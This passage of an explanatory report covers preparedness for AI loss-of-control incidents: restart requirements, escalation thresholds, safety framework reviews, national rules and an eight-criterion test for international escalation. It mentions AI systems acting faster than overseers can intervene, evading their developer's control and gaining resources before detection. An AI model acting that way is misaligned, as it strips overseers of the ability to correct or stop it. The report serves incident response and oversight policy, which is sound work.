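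*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets a still higher bar for restarting an AI system that has caused losses by acting faster than its overseers could intervene. The operators would have to review everything it did during that period, repair the harm, and change the design so that it cannot outpace its overseers again. These requirements would be excessive for a program that sent a few duplicate refunds, but they would have been appropriate for OpenAI's restart of 7 July.

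### Missing thresholds for AI emergencies

Companies and governments have mostly not set such thresholds for the most serious AI incidents. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks. They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

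A written commitment to pause can still leave the threshold undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed a policy under which the developer would pause training if its security fell short, but the chief executive and another officer could approve interim measures that the policy did not define. The reviewers asked for an explicit level of risk at which development would stop, and for conditions under which the developer would withdraw a released model. The developer has since rewritten the policy.

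Governments are writing separate rules. The European Union and California require developers to report serious incidents, and a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common test for when an incident in one country should involve other countries.

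Their test has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. whether AI contributed to the incident;
2. whether the incident is within the scheme's scope;
3. whether it meets a condition for immediate escalation;
4. whether it forms part of a pattern;
5. how severe the harm is;
6. whether it could spread across borders;
7. whether the harm is irreversible;
8. whether it was a near miss.

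The result is escalation, which mobilises an international response, an alert, which offers information or support, or no action.

The third criterion covers dangers for which it would be too late to act once harm was proven. Examples are the theft of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. Read broadly, the last example would have covered the Artifactory break-in that OpenAI discovered before the attack on Hugging Face.

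Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten documented incidents and variations of them. It led to escalation for five, including a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. It produced alerts for two, one of them an exposed database containing 1.5 million login tokens, and no action for three. Ten cases are too few to show how often the test would be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently.

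The exercise exposed three flaws in existing rules that can also affect a company's own thresholds. A rule that requires confirmed harm will miss a danger that has not yet done damage. A rule that is applied to each incident separately will miss several small warnings with one cause. People cannot apply a vague legal phrase under time pressure, so someone has to translate it into a measurable limit beforehand.

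Better criteria would not help if nobody reported the incident. In most cases only the developer can see the early signs, and Gomez and colleagues observe that it also has the least incentive to report them. The developer usually cannot confirm what happens to victims elsewhere, and the authorities that could confirm it do not know to look. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue for mandatory reporting, triggered by what a developer can see in its own systems.
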